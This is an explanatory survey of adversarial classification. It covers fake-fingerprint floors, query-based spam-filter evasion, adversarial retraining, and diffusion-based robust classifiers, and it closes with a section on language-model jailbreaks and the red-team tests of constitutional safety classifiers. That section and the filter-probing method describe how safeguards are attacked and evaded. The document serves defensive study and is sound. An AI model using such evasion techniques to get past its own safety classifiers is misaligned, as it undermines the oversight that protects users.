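Even if a designer correctly predicts how common fake fingerprints will be and how well they will score, some will still get in. One reason is that some attacks look just like legitimate inputs in everything the system measures, so no rule can tell them apart. Better attack modelling can't reduce this overlap. The other reason is that the designer modelled attacks on the old system, while attackers can study the new one and change what they do. Designers can anticipate some of these changes by repeating the simulation against each new version of the classifier.

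### What a perfect copy leaves to work with

Take a system with a face score s₁ and a fingerprint score s₂ that are independent within each class. An impostor has a perfect fake face and presents their own finger. Let h(s₁, s₂) be 1 if the fusion rule accepts a pair of scores and 0 if it rejects it. Writing G for genuine and I for an ordinary impostor, as before,

1 − FRR = ∫∫ h(s₁, s₂) p(s₁ | G) p(s₂ | G) ds₁ ds₂

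SFAR = ∫∫ h(s₁, s₂) p(s₁ | G) p(s₂ | I) ds₁ ds₂

The face score has the same density in both lines, because the fake is perfect. Now let k(s₂) = ∫ h(s₁, s₂) p(s₁ | G) ds₁, which is the probability that the rule accepts someone with fingerprint score s₂ when their face score looks genuine. The two lines become

1 − FRR = ∫ k(s₂) p(s₂ | G) ds₂

SFAR = ∫ k(s₂) p(s₂ | I) ds₂

These are the error rates of a system that ignores the face and accepts each fingerprint score s₂ with probability k(s₂). So for every fusion rule, some fingerprint-only rule has the same FRR and SFAR. The Neyman-Pearson lemma shows that the best fingerprint-only rule is a threshold on the fingerprint's likelihood ratio, so no fusion rule can have a lower SFAR than this threshold at the same FRR. The same argument applies if the face and fingerprint swap roles.

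Suppose, for example, that genuine and impostor scores on the trait the impostor didn't fake follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, and that the genuine mean is d above the impostor mean. To reject only 2% of genuine users, the threshold must be 2.05 below the genuine mean. The lowest possible SFAR is then 1 − Φ(d − 2.05), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z.

| Distance d between the means | Lowest possible SFAR at an FRR of 2% | FRR needed to get the SFAR down to 1% |
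|---|---|---|
| 2 | 52% | 63% |
| 3 | 17% | 25% |
| 4 | 2.6% | 4.7% |

This formula doesn't include the attack prior or the attack component. Modelling the attack well can lower a rule's acceptance rate for fakes to the floor, which may be a large improvement. If the means are four standard deviations apart for fingerprints and three for faces, the plain LLR with an FRR of 2% accepts 60% of perfect fake fingerprints. A well-informed designer can reduce that to nearly 17%, but needs better measurements to go below 17%.

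Adding a third trait, such as voice, would help. Suppose the mean face scores of genuine users and impostors are only two standard deviations apart, and the voice matcher is equally good and independent of the face matcher. Together, the two matchers separate the classes by √(2² + 2²), or about 2.8 standard deviations, which lowers the lowest achievable success rate for a perfect fake fingerprint from 52% to 22%. This improvement lasts only until impostors fake voices too.

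A designer can estimate the floor without making any fakes, because it is the FAR that the remaining matcher would have on its own. With the fingerprint matcher of Fellner and colleagues from the first section, the floor for a perfect fake face is about 0.01% at an FRR of 2%. Against a perfect fake fingerprint, only their weaker face matcher remains, and keeping the floor at 0.01% would mean rejecting about 28% of genuine users.

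The floor can be lower if the assumptions fail. An imperfect fake leaves some evidence of the attack in the score it was meant to copy. If genuine users' scores are correlated, say because careful people get good readings on both sensors, an excellent face score makes a poor fingerprint score more suspicious than it would be by itself.

### The same limit for other attacks

Spam filters also have a minimum error rate, even when they model the attack correctly. Suppose spammers can make "prize" and "meeting" appear exactly as often in spam as in legitimate mail, but still need "free" in half of their messages. If "free" appears in a tenth of legitimate mail, a filter that uses only these three words and blocks 10% of legitimate mail can catch at most half of the spam.

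Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, give a general limit for two classes. If an attacker can make two items from different classes look identical, any classifier gets at most one of them right. Suppose there are ten legitimate and ten malicious items, and the attacker can pair six of the malicious ones with six different legitimate ones in this way. Every classifier then makes at least six mistakes on the twenty items. Bhagoji and colleagues proved that the largest possible number of such pairs is exactly the minimum number of mistakes, provided that the designer can choose any classifier. Dohmatob (2020), in *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness*, derived similar limits that depend on how the data in each class are distributed, not on the classifier.

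When the classes follow bell curves, the minimum error has a simple formula. If two equally common classes have centres four standard deviations apart, the best classifier is wrong 2.3% of the time. If an attacker can move every item by one standard deviation, the minimum error rises to 16%. When there are many features and the attacker can move each one by a limited amount, the attacker can erase the difference between the classes on the features where they differ least. A perfect fake erases the difference between the classes in all of a matcher's scores.

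An attack can succeed even when a better classifier would have resisted it. Bhagoji and colleagues computed the lowest possible error rate under attack for pairs of image classes. Networks trained on simulated attacks had higher error rates than this minimum, and the gap grew with the size of the attack. Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification...*, extended the calculation to more than two classes and found a much bigger gap. *On Achieving Optimal Adversarial Test Error* (2023) proves that training on simulated attacks can bring a simple kind of neural network arbitrarily close to the minimum, at least in idealised settings, though it notes that the minimum itself may be high.

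### Learning a filter from its answers

In the 2004 game, spammers know every probability in the filter. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) asked how much a spammer could find out by sending messages to a test account and checking which ones arrive.

The spammer starts with a message that the filter blocks and one that it delivers, and changes one into the other step by step until the filter's decision switches. This message is so close to the threshold that one more change can determine whether it is blocked, so the next decision shows whether that change helps or hurts the spammer. Since each word has a fixed weight in a linear filter, the spammer can use what they learned from this message in all the others.

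The spammer can evade a filter without reconstructing all of it. Lowd and Meek measured success by how much the spammer's disguise changes the message, compared with the smallest change that would work. For a linear filter that records only whether each word is present, they proved that a spammer can always find a disguise with at most twice as many changes as necessary. The number of test messages needed grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of words. The spammer can do this without knowing whether a particular word ever affects the filter's decision, which can be computationally infeasible to work out. For features that vary continuously, the spammer can get as close to the smallest change as they like.

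They ran the method 1,000 times for each combination of word list and filter, using the two Hotmail filters from their other study. The table gives the median results for two of the lists.

| Filter | Words the spammer could try | Changes in the disguise | Test messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 23,000 dictionary words | 23 | 261,000 |
| Naive Bayes | 1,000 most common words | 34 | 25,000 |
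| Logistic regression | 23,000 dictionary words | 10 | 119,000 |
| Logistic regression | 1,000 most common words | 12 | 10,000 |

More than half of the disguises were within 17% of the lowest possible cost, and none exceeded it by more than 50%. These figures exclude the runs in which the method never found a starting point (16% for naive Bayes and 28% for logistic regression). Lowd and Meek think a real spammer could usually avoid this failure by starting from a different pair of messages.

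A spammer can reuse a list of good words, so finding one can be worth sending hundreds of thousands of test messages. Lowd and Meek found that about 3,000 test messages were enough to produce a list from which 59 words would get a typical blocked message past naive Bayes. About 62,000 test messages reduced that to the 29 words mentioned earlier. They consider 100,000 test messages reasonable for getting 10 million emails delivered. If the filter protects only 1,000 accounts, even 10,000 test messages might be too many.

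Making the filter give wrong answers at random some of the time doesn't help much. The spammer can repeat each test and use the majority answer, while the filter's users see more mistakes.

Training on simulated attacks doesn't remove this weakness. Naive Bayes is still a linear filter after pooled training, so the same guarantee holds for the spammer, though the good words are different. A filter with a separate attack component isn't linear, so the guarantee doesn't cover it, but a spammer can still experiment on it.

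The usual response is to wait for the new attacks and retrain. Lowd and Meek found no other remedy that worked, and they assumed and hoped that the filter's owner can retrain faster than spammers can find new words. In *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification*, Li and Vorobeychik call retraining a weak solution because attackers adapt quickly, while people must label many new messages before the filter can be retrained. If the labels come from the public, attackers can also submit false ones.

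### Retraining until there are no new attacks

A designer doesn't have to wait for real attackers to respond. Li, Vorobeychik and Chen (2016), in *A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification*, have the designer play both sides before releasing the classifier:

1. Train the classifier on the original data.
2. For each malicious item in the original data, work out the attacker's best change against the current classifier.
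3. Add every altered item that isn't already in the training set, with the label malicious, and keep everything added earlier.
4. Retrain, and go back to step 2 until it produces nothing new.

The method works with any learning algorithm. It needs a model of the attacker, who in their version knows the classifier and wants to look as legitimate as possible while changing as little as possible. If f(x) is the classifier's score, positive for malicious, and c(x, x₀) is the cost of turning the original x₀ into x, the attacker chooses x to

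minimise f(x) + c(x, x₀)

and leaves the item alone if the result would still be blocked. For a complicated classifier, the program searches for the answer by changing one feature at a time, and starts again from several random points so that it is less likely to settle for a poor attack.

The three-word filter shows how this differs from a single reply. Suppose spammers can add one word but can't misspell any, and the filter can decide separately on each of the eight combinations of words. The plain filter delivers messages with "free" and "meeting" or with "prize" and "meeting", so spammers add "meeting" to messages that contain just one of the other two words. The designer adds these messages to the training spam, alongside the originals. The retrained filter blocks every message that contains "free" or "prize", with or without "meeting", so adding a word no longer helps spammers. It catches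 70% of spam, the same as the filter in the 2004 game after its reply. That filter let spam through when spammers stopped disguising it, but the retrained filter still blocks undisguised spam because the originals are in its training set. However, it blocks 14.5% of legitimate mail instead of 5.6%.

The 30% of spam that still gets through contains neither "free" nor "prize", so it overlaps with legitimate mail, and more rounds of retraining would not reduce it. If spammers could also misspell both words, they could make any message look like the most ordinary legitimate mail, and retraining would end with a filter that blocks everything. This is no worse than the alternative, because a filter that delivered even one combination of words would deliver all the spam.

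Li and colleagues' guarantee holds because, when the procedure stops, the training set already contains every best attack on the final classifier. The training loss, which is the total penalty for mistakes on the training set, therefore includes the penalties for those attacks as well as for the legitimate items. It is at least as large as the loss the classifier would have on the original data if attackers responded to the classifier. So if the final training loss is low, the classifier resists the modelled attacker on those data. If it is high, the guarantee is of very little use, and the designer can't tell from it whether the cause is overlap or a poor classifier.

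The guarantee has several other conditions:

- The program has to find the attacker's best change every time. If real attackers search better than the program does, the guarantee fails. With random restarts, a weaker version holds with high probability, and in the experiments a few restarts were usually enough.
- The attacker must have only one best change for each item. If two are equally good, the training set may contain the wrong one.
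- The designer can't remove or down-weight the added attacks, even to restore the original balance between the classes.
- The procedure has to stop. It always does if the number of possible items is finite, but that number can be enormous. In practice it took between 5 and 20 rounds.

The proof also concerns the training data and the assumed costs, so it doesn't protect a designer who has the attacker wrong.

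Retraining worked very well in experiments by Li and colleagues, who used handwritten digits and the Enron emails, represented by the frequencies of 2,000 words. They varied the penalty the attacker incurred for each change. When the penalty was low, ordinary logistic regression, support vector machine and neural network classifiers did badly, while the retrained versions did about equally well at every penalty level. Retraining also made naive Bayes substantially more robust in a version that recorded only which words were present. On unaltered digits, the retrained classifiers were never significantly worse than the ordinary ones and were sometimes better.

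They also compared retraining with a method that directly computes the best linear classifier against this kind of attacker. Retraining did nearly as well with 30 words, about the most the exact method can handle.

Most of these tests used the same kind of simulated attacker in training and testing, so they mainly confirm that the procedure does what it was designed to do. When Li and colleagues gave the attacker a different cost formula from the one the designer assumed, the defence still worked. But both formulas penalised large changes more than small ones, so the designer's mistake was fairly mild. A more independent test used ten spam and phishing emails that volunteers, rather than a program, had rewritten to get past a filter. The researchers retrained the filter using a model of how such volunteers behave, then tested it on the volunteers' actual emails. The retrained filter did significantly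 better than the ordinary one, though ten emails is a very small sample.

Repeating the simulation and retraining seems to matter. Li and Vorobeychik (2018), in *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains*, write that neither adding simulated attacks and retraining once nor retraining periodically on new data offers much robustness. In the three-word example, one round was enough because the spammers had so few options. With thousands of words, a filter that has learned to discount one set of good words will usually still have others that spammers can use.

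### Does a defence have to stop every attack?

A defender might reply that this matters little, because a defence only has to make attacks take more effort than they are worth. Lowd and Meek's measure suits this view because it rates a filter by the least effort an attacker needs to disguise a message. A defence can do well on that measure without stopping any attacks. When Lowd and Meek trained logistic regression to rely less on its strongest words, their attacks still worked but needed 60% to 100% more words.

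This reply is right when the attacker's gain is small. Suppose a fake costs $300 to make in the earlier system, where the plain rule accepts 60% of perfect fake fingerprints and the floor is 17%. If the account holds $1,000, one attempt is worth $600 on average against the plain rule and about $170 against a rule near the floor, so hardening makes the attack unprofitable. If the account holds $10,000, the attempt is worth $1,700 even at the floor, so the impostor will still make the fake.

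Retries also raise an attacker's chance of success. If the system allows three independent attempts, a fake that gets in 17% of the time succeeds at least once 43% of the time. Repeated attempts with the same fake will be less independent, but limiting attempts is an easy way to make the attack harder. The equivalent for a spam filter is to make test accounts hard to get.

Evidence from people partly supports the reply. The volunteers who rewrote emails by hand were much worse at evading the filter than the optimised attacks, and Li and colleagues conclude that optimised attacks probably overstate the risk in many settings. If most attackers are like the volunteers, a defence that only removes the easy disguises could stop a large share of them.

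A defender can easily overestimate how much a spammer loses by changing a message to evade a filter. Counting changed words treats each change as a loss, although a spammer loses almost nothing by swapping "money" for "cash". Li and Vorobeychik found that spammers who could make such substitutions lost significantly less by evading the filter, and the more substitutes each word had, the less they lost. Filters with few features were more vulnerable, because spammers could switch to words that the filter didn't track. Treating interchangeable words as one feature often helped a lot on the Enron emails, but it did relatively poorly on another collection.

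An attacker's costs can also fall after the defender has measured them. The first spammer to learn a filter's weak points has to pay for test messages, but can then sell a list of those weak points, so later spammers pay very little. An impostor, however, has to make a new fake finger for each victim, so raising the cost of an attack will probably protect a fingerprint system for longer than it protects a spam filter.

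## Do deep models trained on simulated attacks meet the same limits?

The fusion rules and spam filters described so far are simple enough to work through by hand, whereas deep neural networks can have billions of weights. The 2011 idea was to combine a generative classifier with a model of the expected attack, but researchers have mostly applied these two parts to deep networks separately. Some build generative classifiers from neural networks, usually without modeling an attack, while others train discriminative networks on simulated attacks. Both approaches make networks harder to fool, but training on simulated attacks still protects best against attacks that resemble the simulation.

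### A neural model of each class

Naive Bayes treats features as independent, which is tolerable for words but not for images, where neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours. Li, Bradshaw and Sharma (2019), in *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?*, replaced it with a method they call deep Bayes. It still compares p(x | y) across the classes y, but neural networks supply the probabilities. The model assumes that a short list of hidden numbers z largely determines what an image looks like. For a handwritten digit, these might describe its slant and thickness. In one version,

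p(x | y) = ∫ p(x | z, y) p(z | y) dz

Pixels that are independent once z is known can still depend on each other overall, as the words do in a mixture of ordinary and attacked spam. The integral is too hard to compute exactly, so the classifier uses another network to find likely values of z and averages over ten of them for each class.

Many attacks on image classifiers change the pixels so slightly that people hardly notice. Researchers hoped that a generative model of frogs would still assign a low probability to an attacked picture of an airplane, because the picture looks nothing like a frog.

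Li and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits from MNIST and on the airplanes and frogs from CIFAR-10. Four versions of deep Bayes classified more than 98% of the clean digits correctly. When the attacker could change each pixel by up to 30% of the brightness range, accuracy fell to between 6% and 31% under one attack and between 2% and 9% under another. For airplanes and frogs, clean accuracy was above 90%. With changes of up to 10%, the four versions correctly classified 14% to 66% of the images that every model had got right before the attack. Deep Bayes was far from secure, though it was generally more robust than the discriminative networks in the comparison.

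Li and colleagues also had the classifier reject images that were improbable under its own model, which has a similar effect to the uniform attack component. This check worked on heavily distorted digits, but it missed attacks on images of airplanes and frogs even when the distortion was visible.

The CIFAR-10 experiments with fully generative models used only two classes because these models classified less than half of the clean images correctly when given all ten. Building the generative model on features from an ordinary network raised clean accuracy to about 90%, and the combined model resisted attacks much better than the ordinary network.

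Deep Bayes has no attack component. Li and colleagues suggested making generative classifiers more robust with the approach in the 2011 and 2014 papers by Biggio and colleagues, and looking for efficient ways to apply it to neural models.

### Classifying images with an image generator

Better image generators have since made generative classifiers much more accurate. Many of these generators are diffusion models. During training, a program adds random noise to a picture, and the model learns to predict that noise from the noisy picture and a label such as "frog". To create a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes it step by step.

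The same network can classify a picture without any new training:

1. Add random noise to the picture and keep a record of it.
2. For each class, have the network predict the noise as if the picture belonged to that class.
3. Measure how far each prediction is from the recorded noise.
4. Repeat with different amounts of noise, average the errors for each class, and choose the class with the lowest average.

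If a picture shows an airplane, the network's error should be lower with the label "airplane" than with the label "frog". If e(y) is the suitably weighted average error with label y, then log p(x | y) is roughly a constant minus e(y). For two classes, the log-likelihood ratio of legitimate to malicious is therefore about e(malicious) − e(legitimate). If the malicious label gives an error of 5 and the legitimate label gives 3, the likelihood ratio is about exp(2), or 7.4. This is an approximation because the error gives only a lower bound on the log-probability.

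None of these steps involves attack data. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* used standard training programs for diffusion models without changing any settings. In the notation of the earlier sections, π is zero, and any resistance to attacks comes from how well the network models ordinary images.

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2023) measured that resistance on 512 CIFAR-10 images in *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model*. A plain diffusion classifier got 94% of clean images right. Its accuracy fell to 36% when an attacker could change each colour value by up to 8 steps out of 255. They then added a step before classification that slightly adjusts each image to make it more probable under the model. This raised accuracy under attack to 76% and lowered clean accuracy to 90%.

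They also calculated that an ideal diffusion classifier would classify every attacked image correctly. But their ideal model has the lowest possible error on the test images as well as the training images, so in effect it has memorised them with their labels. A slightly altered image is still closest to its own original, so the model labels it correctly. Like the Neyman-Pearson result, this shows what perfect knowledge of the distribution could achieve, but it provides little evidence about performance on new images.

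Three other generative classifiers in the same comparison did far worse under attack. Two got no attacked images right, and the third got 8% right. Modeling each class protects a classifier only if the models stay accurate on the unusual images attackers produce.

*Emotion Diffusion Classifier with Adaptive Margin Discrepancy Training for Facial Expression Recognition*, a 2026 study, gives more recent figures. Three strong discriminative classifiers recognised the expression on about 92% of clean faces, but on only 16% to 34% of faces under the most damaging of three attacks. The diffusion classifier, which was trained only on clean faces, recognised 89% of clean faces and 72% under the most damaging attack. However, the attacks were fairly weak, with one limited to 50 tries per picture. The training also raised the network's error for wrong labels, which makes it partly discriminative, and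 the study doesn't report how the purely generative version did under these attacks.

Running a diffusion model for every class takes time. In the same study, the diffusion classifier needed about 30 milliseconds per face with one noise level and 143 with ten, compared with 5 to 15 for the discriminative classifiers. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, a standard diffusion classifier with ten noise levels would have to run its network 10,000 times per picture. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, note that this much computation limits both practical use and full testing on ImageNet.

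A related defence uses a diffusion model to clean a picture before an ordinary network classifies it. According to *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025), more thorough tests showed that early reports had overestimated this defence's robustness. Chen and colleagues ran several stronger tests on their own classifier and found little difference, but they could run the most exact test only on a simplified version of the classifier.

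### A generative model that includes the attack

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Classifier Can Do More*, did build the attack into a generative classifier. They model an original picture x, its attacked version x̃ and the label y together:

p(x, x̃, y) = p(x) p(x̃ | x) p(y | x̃, x)

The middle factor describes the attacker's changes, as P(x → x′) did for spam. During training, the program searches for the small change that most lowers each picture's probability under the model, then adjusts the model so that the altered picture is nearly as probable as the original.

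On CIFAR-10, this classifier classified 90.4% of clean images correctly, and 66.3% under a standard set of attacks with the same limit of 8 steps. An earlier model of the same general kind, without the attack term, got 92.9% of clean images right and 4.3% under attack.

Most of that gain doesn't come from modelling the distribution of attacks. When Jiang and colleagues trained one version of their network only to label attacked pictures correctly, it still got 63.0% right under attack. Adding a term that models the attack distribution raised this to 64.7%. Training without that term broke down at the 41st of 100 passes through the data, so the difference may come mainly from more stable training. All the tests used the kind of attack that the model had trained on.

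### Adversarial training

Training a network to label attacked pictures correctly is called adversarial training. It is the discriminative counterpart of adding an attack component. If f is a network with weights θ, and L is the penalty for a wrong or uncertain answer, the program tries to solve

min over θ of Σᵢ max L(f(x′ᵢ; θ), yᵢ), where each x′ᵢ is within a distance ε of xᵢ

The inner maximum is the most damage the attacker can do with a change within the limit ε. The designer looks for the weights that make this damage as small as possible, which gives the outer minimum.

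For a linear classifier, a simple formula gives the most damage an attacker can do. If the score is 2x₁ − x₂ and the attacker can change each feature by up to 0.1, they can lower the score by at most 0.1 × (2 + 1) = 0.3. A deep network has no such formula, so the training program searches for a damaging change in small steps. Huang and colleagues used ten steps per picture. The program repeats the search as the weights change, so the attacks target the current network. In the simplest discriminative version of the 2011 method, by contrast, the simulated samples stay the same throughout training.

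The 2011 method averages over an assumed distribution of attacks, whereas adversarial training uses the worst attack in a set. Adversarial training also alters pictures of every class, not only a malicious one. Its basic formula has no attack prior because the model trains on the worst version of every picture. A common variant weights clean and attacked pictures separately, which requires a choice much like that of π.

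Accuracy under attack has risen considerably, partly because diffusion models can supply extra ordinary pictures, which the training program then attacks like the rest. Huang and colleagues list a network that got 63.4% of attacked CIFAR-10 images right with one million generated pictures and 67.3% with 20 million and longer training. Its accuracy on clean images also rose, from 91.1% to 92.4%. Their own best network used 50 million generated pictures and got 95.1% of clean images and 72.0% of attacked ones right. Its training also encouraged it to represent pictures as a diffusion model does.

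Results on ImageNet are lower. One classifier measured in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) got 79.1% of clean images right and 53.1% under attack, although the attacker could change each colour value by at most 4 steps out of 255.

These altered pictures preserve the difference between the classes, which a perfect fake finger would erase. A person can still tell what each picture shows, but the network fails to use the information that remains. This fits the finding by Bhagoji and colleagues that trained networks make more errors under attack than the data make unavoidable.

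### Attacks outside the simulated set

The diffusion study by Chen and colleagues includes a clear example of training against the wrong attack. One network was trained against attacks that limit the change to each pixel, and another against attacks that limit the total change to the picture. The researchers then tested both on a third kind of attack, which slightly warps the picture. The table gives the share of the 512 images that each classifier got right.

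| Classifier | Clean | Limited change per pixel | Limited total change | Warping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on limited change per pixel | 93% | 71% | 70% | 3% |
| Trained on limited total change | 96% | 53% | 85% | 5% |
| Plain diffusion classifier | 94% | 36% | 77% | 94% |
| Diffusion classifier with the adjustment step | 90% | 76% | 82% | 89% |

Each trained network did better than the other on the attack it was trained on and kept much of its accuracy on the similar one, but both failed against warping. The diffusion classifiers had not been trained for any of these attacks, so they could not be hurt by training for the wrong one. Their results on warping may overstate their robustness, though. The plain diffusion classifier got exactly as many images right with warping as without, which could mean that it is very robust to warping or that the attack was poorly suited to it.

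How much protection carries over also depends on the network. Huang and colleagues trained two ImageNet networks against attacks that limit the change to each pixel. One classified 49% of images correctly under that attack and 40% under an attack that limits the total change, while the other got 52% and 53%. The limits for the two attacks aren't directly comparable, but the networks differed by 3 points on the first attack and 13 on the second, so similar results on the expected attack don't guarantee similar results on another.

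Small differences between attacks can matter too. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) describes networks trained on pictures partly covered by geometric patterns, which coped with new arrangements of the patterns but not with new colours. A designer who tested only new arrangements might wrongly conclude that the networks ignored patterns in general.

One response is to train on more kinds of attack, much like using the family of simulated fakes in the biometric example, but defending against one kind can weaken the defence against another. *TaFD* (2026) explains how this conflict can arise between attacks that make tiny changes to fine detail and attacks that change colours or shapes across the whole picture. Designers can also update the network when a new attack appears. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025)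 does this for a sequence of attacks, using less computation than the similar repeated retraining described earlier.

### Safety classifiers for language models

Companies that offer language models also train classifiers on simulated attacks. A jailbreak is a way of wording requests so that a model gives harmful information it would normally refuse. A universal jailbreak works on most questions about a subject, such as chemical weapons.

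Anthropic's defence against these attacks begins with a constitution, a plain-language list of rules for permitted and forbidden content. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) had a language model write harmful and harmless requests and answers based on these rules. Programs then rewrote the examples in many forms, including other languages and known jailbreak styles, and generated further simulated attacks. The researchers also added a large pool of harmless requests. They trained one classifier to check what users ask and another to check the answer as the model writes it, so the system can stop the answer partway through.

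They built two main versions and invited 405 people to attack the first, which was very strict. An estimated 183 took part actively, spending more than 3,000 hours in total and competing for rewards of up to $15,000. The attackers had to find one method that would get the model to answer ten forbidden questions. Nobody got answers to all ten with even half the detail that an unprotected model would give. But this version refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which would make it useless as a product.

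The second version was far more practical. In automated tests, the classifiers reduced the success rate of jailbreak attempts from 86% to under 5%, even though the attempts used forms of rewriting that had not appeared in training. In a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, the system refused about 19 more than it did without the classifiers, an increase of 0.38 percentage points. It also used 23.7% more computation. The increase in refusals was more noticeable for questions about chemistry.

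So people had attacked the version that refused too much, but the usable version had faced only automated attacks. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) had people attack a system of the earlier design with a low refusal rate, along with three newer systems. They counted an attack as high-risk if it got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers. The table gives the computation each system needs as a percentage of what the earlier design needs.

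| System | High-risk attacks found | Requests by testers | Ordinary traffic refused | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100% |
| One classifier for question and answer together | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two stages | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 28% |
| Production version | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

Four of the 13 attacks on the earlier design got answers to all the questions at that level of detail. None did so against the production version, which refused only 1 in 2,000 ordinary requests. Some of those refusals may have been correct, so the rate of wrongful refusals could be lower.

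The production version needs little extra compute because its first stage is a very simple classifier, a weighted sum of the protected model's own internal activity, which the model computes anyway. This stage sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier. If the earlier design adds about 24% to the compute needed to run a model, as Sharma and colleagues estimated for theirs, the production version would add about 1%. This figure is rough because the classifiers in the two papers protect different models.

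The counts of successful attacks are too small to rank the systems precisely. If the production version were no better than the two-stage system, testers making 198,000 requests would find 1.7 high-risk attacks on average, and would find one or none almost half the time. Even if it were no better than the earlier design, they would find one or none about 12% of the time. These estimates treat the requests as independent, but testers build on their earlier attempts. Cunningham and colleagues also report that experts working outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, with substantial effort.

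### How far the comparison goes

The main choices in the older method have counterparts here. The share of harmful training examples that programs disguise corresponds to the attack prior π, and those programs define the attack component q, though nobody writes down a formula for either. Sharma and colleagues found that classifiers generally caught more attacks when training included more kinds of rewriting, just as a family of simulated fakes gave the best average result in the fingerprint example.

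Some harmful answers look harmless without the question, so a classifier that sees only the answer can't reliably catch them, however well its designer simulates attacks. Examining the question and answer together improves detection, much as adding a second sensor improves a biometric system that one good fake can fool.

A language model can recognise the same meaning in different words, so a classifier built from one is much more likely than naive Bayes to recognise "pr1ze" as "prize". This may be why the safety classifiers coped so well with new forms of rewriting, while the fingerprint detectors in LivDet2025 often missed fakes made by a less familiar method. An attacker can change the wording of a request, but still needs the answer to contain the harmful information.

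Unlike with perfect fake fingerprints, designers also can't calculate the lowest possible success rate for jailbreaks, because nobody can write down the distributions of harmful and harmless conversations. The extra refusals of chemistry questions suggest that these distributions overlap, since students and attackers may need some of the same facts. But when a jailbreak succeeds, the designer often can't tell whether a better classifier would have stopped it.

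An impostor loses nothing by making a fake finger more convincing, but disguising a request can make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues found that one kind of disguise cut a model's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions from 74% to 49%, and another cut it to 32%. They are worried by the wide gap between the two results, which suggests that attackers can find disguises that do less damage.
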